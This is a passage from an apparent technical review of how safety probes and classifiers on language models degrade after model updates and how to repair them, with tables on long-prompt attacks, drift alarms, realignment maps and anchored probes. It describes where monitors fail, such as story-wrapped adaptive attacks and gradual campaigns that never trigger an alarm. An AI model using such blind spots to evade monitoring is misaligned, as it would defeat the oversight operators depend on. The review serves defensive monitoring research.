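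Some changes are predictable enough to design for, such as a shift to much longer prompts. On very long prompts, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe, which averages scores over all tokens, missed nearly every attack. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score +5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks benign. If the probe instead averages over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result, it gets +5.

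Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because more stretches could cross the threshold. The long prompts in the test average more than 900,000 tokens, enough for 90,000 separate ten-token stretches. If each benign stretch independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, about 9% of these prompts will raise a false alarm, compared with 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts.

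The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small network first transforms each token's activation, and the probe then takes a weighted average within each ten-token window, with weights that depend on the activations, before it picks the highest window. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for other designs. The weighted error in the last column covers nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily:

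| Error (%) | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Attention (weighted average over all tokens) | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
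| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

The selected probe caught 97% of long attacks, although its training and validation data contained no long prompts. An attention probe trained on labelled long prompts did about as well, but training it took 22 times as much computing because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. For this change, which the developers could foresee and describe, a better design removed the need for labelled long prompts and for most of the computing.

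It helped much less with the other changes. The training data included attacks that build up over several turns, yet the selected probe missed a quarter of such attacks in the test. It also missed 42% of the adaptive attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote by hiding a harmful request inside a story. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

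A cascade uses the probe alone for clear cases and passes prompts with middling scores to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of prompts as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. In the paper's table, Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower weighted errors than any probe, although the text states that one probe by itself outperforms all the language models.

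None of these probes received new labels after training, and the study did not follow them over time. It therefore shows how well a fixed probe handles certain changes, but not how often a deployed probe would need retraining.

### An alarm without labels and a repair with them

Weekly labelling is wasteful if nothing has changed. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor a safety classifier without labels and request labels only after an alarm. They leave the classifier unchanged and train probes on its internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong under the operator's written policy. If that probability is above one half, the system reverses the verdict.

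Each verdict has its own probe. A "safe" verdict is wrong when the text is harmful and an "unsafe" verdict is wrong when it is harmless, so the same sign of harm makes a "safe" verdict more likely to be wrong and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right. A single linear probe has to use one set of weights for both. Rescaling its output separately for each verdict can reverse the direction of an effect, but cannot change which combination of features the probe uses. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons across three classifiers and two datasets.

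These corrections need many labels at the start, roughly 9,400 on one dataset and 13,100 on the other. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied them by applying the written policy. Measured against its labels, the corrections improved all three classifiers on both datasets and caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. Agreement with human labels rose in four of the six cases but fell in two. The largest fall was for WildGuard on its own dataset, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard already agreed with the human annotators more often than GPT-5-Nano did, so moving it towards GPT-5-Nano's labels reduced that agreement.

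The alarm uses the same error estimates. For each verdict, the system counts the items whose estimated probability of being classified correctly is below 50% and the items for which it is below 95%, then compares both counts with their usual rates on earlier traffic. A running total grows when doubtful verdicts become more frequent and shrinks when they return to normal. The alarm goes off when this total passes a preset limit.

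Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 with simulated campaigns, each made up of items from one category of harm, such as fraud or violence, that was missing from the probes' training data. The campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs (ten categories with ten random seeds each), when the campaign made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 items from the campaign would already have arrived. The tests did not include a campaign that levels off at 1% of traffic, which may be closer to what a large public service would face.

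On traffic without a campaign, the alarm went off in 14 of 90 runs. A simpler monitor, which only checks whether the distribution of the classifier's scores has changed, gave no false alarms in the same 90 runs. It also detected all 100 campaigns, though slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%. The more complex error estimates may therefore add little to detection. Their main advantage is that the probes behind them take little compute to refit.

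### What counted as a repair

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items, refits the probes on them, and tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. The new probes pass if, compared with before the campaign, the share of harmful items caught has fallen by at most 5 percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked has risen by at most 5. If they fail, the operator can label 300 more items, up to four rounds in all. This process succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them after the first round. Episodes used a median of 600 labels and at most 1,500, again from GPT-5-Nano. With as many labels as the data could supply, up to 3,720, the number of successes rose only to 87.

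The figure of 79 overstates how much refitting helped. On the test items, the new probes caught more harmful items than the old ones in 44 of these episodes, the same share in 27, and a smaller share in 8. So in 35 episodes, the old probes already met the requirement on harmful items. The new probes blocked fewer harmless items in only 12 of the 79 episodes, so the old probes would have passed the whole test in at least 23. In those episodes, the labels were still useful for confirming that the system met its standard, but refitting was unnecessary.

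The test is also imprecise. With 300 items, the measured share of harmful items caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted loss. Sandoval and Topcu looked more closely at one episode that still failed after thirteen rounds of labelling. They fine-tuned the classifier on 480 of the labelled items and refitted the probes, and it passed a larger test of 2,820 items with all five random seeds. But the original classifier with refitted probes also passed the larger test, so the episode does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

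Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of different campaigns against the same system. After each successful repair, the monitor adopted the current mix of traffic, including the campaign, as its new reference. The sequences reached 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 repairs, using 1,500 to 3,300 labels each. Three ended because a repair failed. In the other two, a new campaign never set off the alarm, after earlier ones had raised attack material to 43% and 54% of the reference traffic. Without an alarm, the system requested no labels, so the operator could not find out whether the campaign was doing any harm.

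## Can the new representation be mapped back to the old one?

After a model update, an operator can run the same texts through the old and new versions and learn a map from the new vectors back to the old ones. The operator then applies the old classifier, with its weights and threshold unchanged, to the mapped vectors. This method, called realignment, needs no labels. When Duan tried it on stale probes, it restored nearly all the AUROC that the most fragile ones had lost. It is much less reliable at restoring the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, and one version disrupted that rate in cases where the update had barely changed it.

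Realignment works because the operator knows which new vector belongs to which old one. Domain adaptation methods don't use these pairings. They make the new vectors resemble the old ones as a group, which can leave a frozen classifier no more accurate than chance.

### Why matching the distributions is not enough

Adding some spread to each class in the earlier two-dimensional example shows the problem. Harmful texts are centred at (1, 0) and benign ones at (−1, 0). The two classes are equally common, and each has a variance of 0.25 in both directions. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998. An update then rotates every vector anticlockwise by 90 degrees, which moves the class centres to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first coordinate now contains only noise, so the AUROC drops to 0.5.

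CORAL, the covariance-matching method described earlier, does not help. Before the update, the first coordinate had a total variance of 1.25 (0.25 within each class and 1 from the distance between the centres) and the second had 0.25. The rotation swaps these variances. To swap them back, CORAL multiplies the first coordinate by √(1.25/0.25) = 2.24 and the second by √(0.25/1.25) = 0.45. The covariances now match exactly, but the first coordinate is still noise and the AUROC is still 0.5.

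A method that matches the whole distribution would have to rotate the vectors, but without labels, both directions would seem to match equally well. A clockwise turn takes harmful texts back to (1, 0), while an anticlockwise turn takes them to (−1, 0), where the benign texts used to be. If benign texts were more common, the larger group could be used to identify the right direction, but only while the class proportions stayed roughly the same.

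| Map applied to the new vectors | What matches the old vectors | AUROC of the frozen classifier | Lowest sum of old and new error for one linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The mean | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| CORAL | The mean and covariance | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Clockwise turn | Every vector | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| Anticlockwise turn | The whole distribution | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The last column gives λ*, the joint-error term in the domain adaptation bound, calculated here for linear classifiers. CORAL makes the covariances agree but more than doubles λ*. The anticlockwise turn removes all distance between the two distributions and raises λ* to 1, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

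Here, one text's old and new vectors are enough to show which turn recovers the old representation, even if we don't know whether the text is harmful. Suppose the old vector was (1.2, −0.3) and the new one is (0.3, 1.2). Turning the new vector 90° clockwise gives the old one, while turning it 90° anticlockwise gives (−1.2, 0.3).

Matching the scores instead of the vectors has a similar limit. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim summarise, is about probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. It shows that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

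Real updates are usually easier to correct than a 90-degree rotation. When Shire and Kim recomputed each feature's mean and standard deviation on the new model, the false-positive rate returned to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target in all nine Phase 1 cells. Correcting the means alone gave about three quarters of the improvement. However, the recomputation worked only when half the reference set was harmful, as in the probe's training data. When the reference set was ordinary traffic, 1% of it harmful, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target.

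### Two ways to fit the map

Let the columns of a matrix A be the old vectors of a set of texts, minus the mean old vector. Let the columns of B be the new vectors of the same texts, in the same order, minus the mean new vector. The task is to find a matrix W such that WB is close to A.

Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large entries. It minimises

‖A − MB‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The solution is M = ABᵀ(BBᵀ + λI)⁻¹. (This λ is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with λ* above.)

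Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises ‖A − RB‖² over matrices R with RᵀR = I. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of ABᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal.

To map a new vector, the operator subtracts the mean new vector, multiplies by M or R, and adds the mean old vector. Both methods therefore undo a shift of the whole space, but they differ in what else they can undo:

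| Change caused by the update | Ridge | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| All vectors shift by the same amount | Undone | Undone |
| The space rotates | Undone, with some shrinkage | Undone |
| Some directions stretch or shrink | Undone, given enough pairs | Not undone |
| Vectors have more or fewer entries | Can be handled directly | Needs padding or a projection first |
| Texts move in ways that no linear map describes | Not undone | Not undone |
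| The model no longer separates the classes | Not undone | Not undone |

In the rotation example, Procrustes recovers the old vectors exactly. Ridge shrinks them, most of all in directions with little variance. With a penalty equal to a tenth of the average variance per direction, the first coordinate shrinks to 94% of its old size and the second to 77%. This could matter for privacy probes if Duan is right that they depend on low-variance directions.

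Procrustes has the opposite weakness. If the update also halves the length of every vector, Procrustes rotates the vectors back but leaves them at half their length. The AUROC is again 0.998, since the ranking does not depend on scale. But only 0.4% of benign texts now reach the threshold that 1% used to reach, and the share of harmful texts detected falls from 95% to 91%.

### Repairing stale probes

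Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, 54 for each of the four monitors, covering three updates. For each combination of model, update and layer, Duan fitted one map on unlabelled prompts not used for testing. The frozen probe then scored the mapped activations. If realignment failed, Duan planned to try more demanding repairs in turn: recalibrating the scores, training a new head on a few labels, and full retraining.

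None of these was needed. In 105 cells the probe had not lost enough to require repair, and realignment repaired the other 111:

| Monitor | Cells repaired, of 54 | Change in AUROC before repair | AUROC on the old model | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | −0.13 to −0.15 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | −0.017 under the privacy adapter, larger under safety-style updates | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
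| High stakes | 24 | −0.013 to −0.045 | – | – |
| Refusal | 9 | −0.001 to −0.010 | – | – |

The count of 111 successes out of 111 is less impressive than it sounds because success is defined leniently. A repair counts if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or brings AUROC above 0.70. Under the first condition, a harmfulness probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass by recovering to 0.90. Read literally, the second condition can be met with no repair at all, since a privacy probe that has dropped from 0.855 to 0.715 is already above 0.70.

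The AUROC values are better evidence. Privacy probes regained 92% to 102% of the AUROC they had lost, and harmfulness probes regained 99% to 111%, about as much as Duan's freshly trained probes recovered in a separate check. These are the best values reached without labels, so they may be slightly too high if Duan compared several maps on the test prompts.

Two controls show that the pairing was responsible. In one, Duan shuffled the pairs, matching each new vector with the old vector of a different text, and in the other, Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. Both made the probes perform far worse than no repair. The shuffled control is directly relevant to distribution matching because shuffling keeps both sets of vectors intact and destroys only the information about which belong together. ABᵀ is then close to zero, so a least-squares map sends nearly every text to the average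 old vector, and a probe can no longer rank them.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning mostly moves the signal in a way that a simple map can reverse. However, it comes from only two models, and Duan judged the repairs by AUROC, which does not show whether the old threshold would have worked on the mapped activations.

### What happens at the old threshold

Shire and Kim note that Duan gives a map without saying how it was fitted, so they tested both ridge and Procrustes. They fitted each map on 1,000 stored benign prompts, kept the probe and threshold frozen, and counted how often the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5. For a 1% target, that means a rate above 1.5% or below 0.67%.

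| Cases with a false-positive rate outside this range | No repair | Ridge | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Phase 2 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | – | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The no-repair column is calculated from the published ratios, which compare the new rate with the rate before the update rather than with the target. The rate before the update was nearly the same as the target, so the comparison should be approximately accurate. In Phase 2, ridge pushed the rate out of range in six cases where the update had left it within range. Procrustes did better, but it fixed only three of the nine Phase 1 cases and gave no overall improvement in Phase 2.

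Both maps looked fine by AUROC, and the realigned probe never met Duan's criteria for staleness. But neither did the frozen probe, so realignment had no damaged ranking to repair after these updates. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Duan shows that realignment can restore a damaged ranking, while Shire and Kim show that an intact ranking after realignment is little evidence that the threshold still works.

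Shrinkage explains part of ridge's failure. A least-squares prediction varies less than the quantity it predicts. If the map explains 81% of the variance in the old benign scores, the mapped scores have 90% of the old standard deviation. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean is then 2.58 above it, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. A 6% drop in the standard deviation is enough to take the rate out of the permitted range.

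Shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim had predicted how much of the old spread each map would preserve, and the prediction failed. They also calculated the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the mapped scores, as in their earlier test. The calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in every comparison for Procrustes, but in only 56% of Phase 1 and 63% of Phase 2 comparisons for ridge. Ridge must therefore also have changed the shape of the upper tail, which determines false alarms.

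The number of pairs probably matters too. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 1,000 centred vectors span at most 999 directions. Ridge discards any part of a new text's activation that lies in the remaining directions. The pairs give Procrustes no information about those directions either, but the version Shire and Kim used picks the rotation closest to the identity, so it keeps that part of the activation.

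A separate test on seven Phase 1 updates fits this explanation. Shire and Kim fitted the maps on more than 4,000 prompts, including harmful ones. Ridge was not clearly worse than no repair for any of the seven updates, although they had expected it to be worse for at least four. With the probes they had selected, ridge came closer to the target than Procrustes for five updates, but with the library's weaker default penalty on the probe's weights, Procrustes came closer for six. This reversal is not surprising, because a weakly penalised probe can put large weights on low-variance directions, which ridge shrinks most. However, nobody has run a comparison that varies only the number of pairs.

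Realignment resists tampering well. Shire and Kim replaced up to 1% of the reference prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. This changed the realigned false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases, all with ridge. The harmful prompts presumably do so little damage because each still provides a correct pair of vectors.

### Why a refitted probe can do better

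Realignment has a ceiling, which is easiest to see for ridge. Let w be the frozen probe's weights. The realigned probe computes wᵀM from the new vector, and

wᵀM = (wᵀA)Bᵀ(BBᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Here wᵀA lists the old probe's scores, apart from a constant. The right-hand side is exactly what ridge regression gives when it predicts those scores directly from the new vectors. So a frozen probe applied after a ridge map is the same as a new linear probe trained to imitate the old one. The new probe is trained on the old probe's scores, including the wrong ones, without using any labels.

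A refitted probe learns from true labels, so it can improve if the new model separates the classes better. Shire and Kim's refitting test provides some evidence that new models do. AUROC rose from the base model to its instruct version in all eight comparisons, with a median gain of 0.006.

*Fighting the Drift*, the OLMo-3 study, compared realigned and refitted probes over several stages of post-training. According to Shire and Kim's summary, realignment without labels closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one, but it could level off below the refitted probe and sometimes did worse than using the frozen probe without a map.

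The first shortfall is expected from a method that imitates the old probe. The second may occur when an update changes little. Probe directions in OLMo models barely move after supervised fine-tuning, so at the later stages a map has little to correct but still adds its own error. This explanation is a guess, because the summary does not include the stages at which realignment fell behind.

### Mapping between models of different sizes

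A linear map can also connect models whose vectors differ in length, because M does not have to be square. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family.

They trained two maps at once, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back. They trained each map to reproduce the activations of the model it mapped to, and added a penalty for maps that did not reverse each other. Layer numbers don't match between models of different depth, so they fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated with it best.

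To see how much information the maps preserved, Chen and colleagues fed the mapped activations into the remaining layers of the receiving model and measured its loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller model alone | Smaller model, fed from the larger | Larger model alone | Larger model, fed from the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
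| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

An operator who moves from a small model to a larger one needs the map from larger to smaller, because the old probe takes the smaller model's vectors as input. Mapping in that direction raised the loss by 8% to 17%. The maps preserved most but not all of what the smaller model uses.

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them, without retraining, to activations mapped from Pythia 160M. On average over eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. The researchers also tested probes that read between 1 and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On most datasets, the transferred probes did much better than probes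 on random features, and retraining them almost closed the remaining gap.

Results for steering vectors were less consistent. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, and shifting the activations along it changes the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language and transferred them to the 9B model. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as one computed on the larger model, and for others it hardly worked. A map that is good on average can evidently still miss particular directions, and a safety probe usually depends on a single direction.

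The probe results also come from very small models and measure accuracy, which is a less demanding test than a strict false-positive target. If a map raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, accuracy on evenly split data would fall by only one point, but an operator would have three times as many false alarms to handle.

### Why good search results do not guarantee a working threshold

Realignment has its highest success rates in search. A vector database stores an embedding for each document and answers a query by finding the stored vectors closest to the query's embedding. A company that replaces its embedding model normally has to recompute every stored vector. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) instead maps each new query's embedding into the old space and leaves the database unchanged.

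Vejendla fitted the maps on 20,000 pairs and tested them on databases of a million items. Besides Procrustes, the test included a low-rank linear map and a small neural network. The table gives the share of the new model's ten best results that each method found, relative to recomputing the whole database:

| Data and change of model | No map | Procrustes | Low-rank linear map | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
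| News articles, MiniLM to MPNet | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Encyclopedia entries, MiniLM to MPNet | 0.589 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Short emotional texts, MiniLM to MPNet | 0.723 | 0.953 | 0.967 | 0.984 |
| Images, smaller to larger CLIP | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| News articles, GloVe to MPNet | 0.213 | 0.587 | 0.632 | 0.715 |

MiniLM and MPNet are both transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The last row is therefore a much larger change, and even the best map missed more than a quarter of the results. For the change from MiniLM to MPNet, 5,000 pairs were enough for the small network to exceed 0.97 on news articles.

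The high figures need independent confirmation. A perfect map would turn each new query into its old vector, so the search would return the old model's ten best results. If those results include 99% of the new model's, the two models agree almost completely on the ten nearest items out of a million, and the upgrade hardly changed the search. The column without a map is also odd. MiniLM's vectors have 384 entries and MPNet's have 768, and the two models were trained separately, so a raw MPNet query should find almost nothing useful among MiniLM vectors.

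Even if the figures are right, they would not transfer directly to a classifier with a fixed threshold. Search compares stored items with each other for a single query, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change their ranking. Suppose a map returns every vector at 80% of its proper length. The stored vectors all have length 1, so the order of a query's neighbours stays the same. A classifier, however, adds a constant to w·z and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Suppose w·z was 3, the constant is −2.6 and the threshold is 0. The text scored 0.4 before the map, so the classifier flagged it. After the map, w·z is 2.4 and the score is −0.2, so the classifier no longer flags the text.

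Search also uses the whole vector, whereas a probe uses only one direction in it. In a vector with 768 entries, an average direction holds 0.13% of the total variance, so a map could reproduce 99.8% of the variance and still lose the direction the probe uses.

Rare mapping failures also harm a classifier more than a search system. Misplacing 1% of queries lowers search quality by about 1%, but pushing an extra 1% of benign texts over a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate doubles the false alarms. The failures Vejendla examined mostly involved rare names and documents on the border between two topics. Unusual wording and borderline content are also common in the texts that are hardest for a safety classifier to label.

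One map may not suit all texts. Vejendla built an artificial update that moved half the categories of encyclopedia entries by a linear rule and distorted the other half in a more complex way. A single network found 85% of the right results, while two networks, one for each half, found 94%. Safety training might have a similar effect if it moves dangerous-sounding prompts differently from ordinary ones. A map fitted mainly on ordinary traffic would then be least accurate on the prompts closest to the threshold.

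## Can an update be made harmless in advance?

Fitting a map back to the old representation has to wait until the new model exists, but the builders of a classifier, or of the model beneath it, can prepare the classifier earlier. A 2026 test used probes that took input from six layers at once and represented each text by its distances to a fixed set of other texts. After fine-tuning, these probes lost less than half as much AUROC as ordinary probes. The model's builders can also train each new version so that old classifiers still work on it. In a test on product recommendations, this kept frozen classifiers within 1% of their old performance on average over four updates, but the recommendations got about 3% worse.

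### Describing a text by its angles to other texts

Rotating the whole space changes the vectors but not the angles between them. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, therefore describe an input by its angles to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. Each coordinate of this relative representation is the cosine of the angle between the input's vector and one anchor's. With 300 anchors, the relative representation has 300 coordinates, however many the model's own vectors have.

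In the earlier two-dimensional example, a 90-degree turn moved harmful texts from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and left the frozen probe useless. Suppose the probe instead adds up a text's cosines with two anchors, P and Q, and flags the text if the total is above 0:

| | Before | After a 90-degree turn | After adding (0, 2) to every vector instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors P and Q | (3, 4) and (4, −3) | (−4, 3) and (3, 4) | (3, 6) and (4, −1) |
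| Harmful text | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Benign text | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Harmful text's cosines | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 1.00 and 0.22 |
| Benign text's cosines | −0.60 and −0.80 | −0.60 and −0.80 | 0.60 and −0.65 |
| Scores, harmful and benign | 1.40 and −1.40 | 1.40 and −1.40 | 1.22 and −0.05 |

The rotation doesn't change the scores, provided the operator also runs the anchors through the new model, but a shift of the whole space moves the benign text's score almost to the threshold. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that networks often contain normalisation layers that centre their vectors. An operator can also cancel the shift by subtracting the anchors' mean vector, separately for each model version, before computing the cosines. This is worth doing for safety probes, because correcting the means accounted for most of the benefit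 when Shire and Kim restandardised features after an update.

Cosines also change if an update stretches some directions more than others, but the whitened inner product xᵀS⁻¹a, where S is the covariance matrix of the centred vectors, stays the same. If an update multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix A, S becomes ASAᵀ and the A's cancel. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) builds on such products. However, S has to be estimated again for each version, which takes many texts when the vectors have thousands of entries.

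Anchors rely on the same paired texts as the maps in the last section, but they require no fitting when the update arrives. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), relative representations let researchers join parts of networks that differ in random seed, architecture or training language, without further training.

### A probe made of ten activations

Leask and Al Moubayed apply a related idea to the probe's weights. They rewrite the weight vector as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, and report that the probe still does its task as well as before. An operator could then store the ten texts t₁ to t₁₀ and their coefficients, and rebuild the probe on each new version:

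old probe: w = c₁f(t₁) + … + c₁₀f(t₁₀)

new probe: w′ = c₁f′(t₁) + … + c₁₀f′(t₁₀)

With a coefficient of ½ on one harmful text and −½ on one benign text, w before the 90-degree turn is ½(1, 0) − ½(−1, 0) = (1, 0). After the turn, w′ is (0, 1), which separates the classes on the new version. If the coefficients add up to zero, shifting the whole space also leaves w′ unchanged, although the operator still has to adjust the constant b. The score w′·f′(x) is a weighted sum of inner products between the new text and the stored ones, so the method amounts to a linear probe on a relative representation with ten anchors.

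Leask and Al Moubayed used their method to study why probes trained on a base model can do badly on a fine-tuned one, and found that in some cases this was partly due to a simple transformation of the representation space. This fits Duan's finding that fine-tuning mostly moves the signal without erasing it. With only ten texts, though, the rebuilt probe will be skewed if safety training moves the representation of one of them in an unusual way.

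### Moving a probe to another model

Bakker and Louizos tested anchored probes on language models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026). They use angles as coordinates instead of cosines. Local anchored probes measure angles at one layer, while global anchored probes first join the activations from many layers into one long vector. The cosine between two such vectors is a weighted average of the cosines at the separate layers, so researchers don't have to match the layers of one model to those of another.

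They trained each probe on one model and applied it unchanged to another, after running the anchors through the second model without labels. On two collections of prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, the probe had to predict whether a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, would call the model's answer unsafe. On mathematics problems, it had to predict from the first 128 tokens whether the model's solution would turn out to be right. The "pool" in the table is the set of models that Bakker and Louizos used for development, and the last two columns are models outside it:

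| AUROC | Standard probe, same model | Global anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model in the pool | Same, applied to Gemma 3 12B | Same, applied to GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | – | 0.524 |

Ordinary probes mostly do not transfer from one model to another. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose vectors have the same length, ordinary probes scored at chance on the main tasks, while anchored probes kept much of their accuracy.

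But an anchored probe can fail even when the new model contains the information it needs. On the mathematics task, the transferred probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. The low BeaverTails figures are less certain, because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' answers were unsafe. AUROC also understates the damage at strict thresholds. In a related test, in which the monitored model had to judge its own answers, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890 on transfer, while recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. An operator of a safety classifier would require a false-positive rate far below 10%.

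### Anchored probes after an update

For updates, Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's set-up. They trained probes on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models and froze them, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. At first they compared each text's new activation with the anchors' old ones. In a second test, they ran the anchors through the updated model as well, which the theory requires. The table gives the change in AUROC in hundredths:

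| Model, update and number of examples | Standard | Local, old anchors | Local, updated anchors | Global, old anchors | Global, updated anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, QLoRA, 256 | −9.3 | −7.4 | −6.8 | −4.2 | −3.4 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −7.6 | −3.3 | −5.8 |
| 3B, LoRA, 256 | −9.7 | −6.8 | −4.0 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| 3B, LoRA, 512 | −8.0 | −4.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 | −6.5 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 256 | −4.8 | −6.7 | −3.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
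| 7B, QLoRA, 512 | −5.8 | −7.5 | −4.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| 7B, LoRA, 256 | −8.1 | −13.0 | −6.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 7B, LoRA, 512 | −5.1 | −6.5 | −3.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

With old anchors, the local probes did better than standard ones on the 3B model and worse on the 7B model. There was little reason to expect a gain. If the probe is linear and uses cosines, its score is

v₁ cos(z, a₁) + v₂ cos(z, a₂) + … = (v₁a₁/‖a₁‖ + v₂a₂/‖a₂‖ + …) · z/‖z‖.

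The bracketed expression is a fixed vector as long as the anchors' activations stay fixed, so this is an ordinary linear probe on activations scaled to length 1. Such a probe cannot undo a rotation. This doesn't explain why the 7B results were worse than the standard probe's, and neither do Bakker and Louizos.

With updated anchors, local probes lost less than standard ones in all eight rows, as the theory predicts. However, when Bakker and Louizos used cosines instead of angles, this was true only on the 3B model. The two measures should behave alike unless the activations are nearly parallel. For example, cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 are almost the same, but they correspond to angles of 8.1 and 11.5 degrees. Activations would be nearly parallel if they shared a large common component. The formula for the anchored probes doesn't subtract a mean, so centring the vectors first might help.

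The global probes did best, but the anchors may not be the reason. Here each global probe read all six layers that Duan had monitored, while each standard probe read only one, and the published losses for the standard probes are averages over the six. A disturbance in a single layer does less harm to a probe that reads six. When Bakker and Louizos only quantised the 3B model, the standard probes lost up to 3.6 hundredths, mostly at one layer, and the global probes lost at most 0.3. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would show how much the anchors contribute, but the update tables do not include one.

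The global probes also started from a higher AUROC, where the same loss of separation between the classes lowers the score less. On the 3B model they began at 0.993 and the local probes at 0.938. If the scores follow bell curves, the average loss with old anchors was roughly 30% of the distance between the classes for the global probes and 25% for the local ones, so the global probes' advantage on that model came from their better start. On the 7B model the losses were about 10% and 37%, so the global probes were more robust. An operator would prefer the global probes on both models because they ended with the higher AUROC. But the update test reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether an old threshold would have kept its false-positive rate.

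### Training on noise or on several versions

A developer can also keep the model's own activations as input and train the probe to tolerate changes in them. The simplest way is to add random noise to the training activations. With squared error and independent noise of variance σ² in every entry, the average effect is

average of (w·(z + noise) − y)² = (w·z − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

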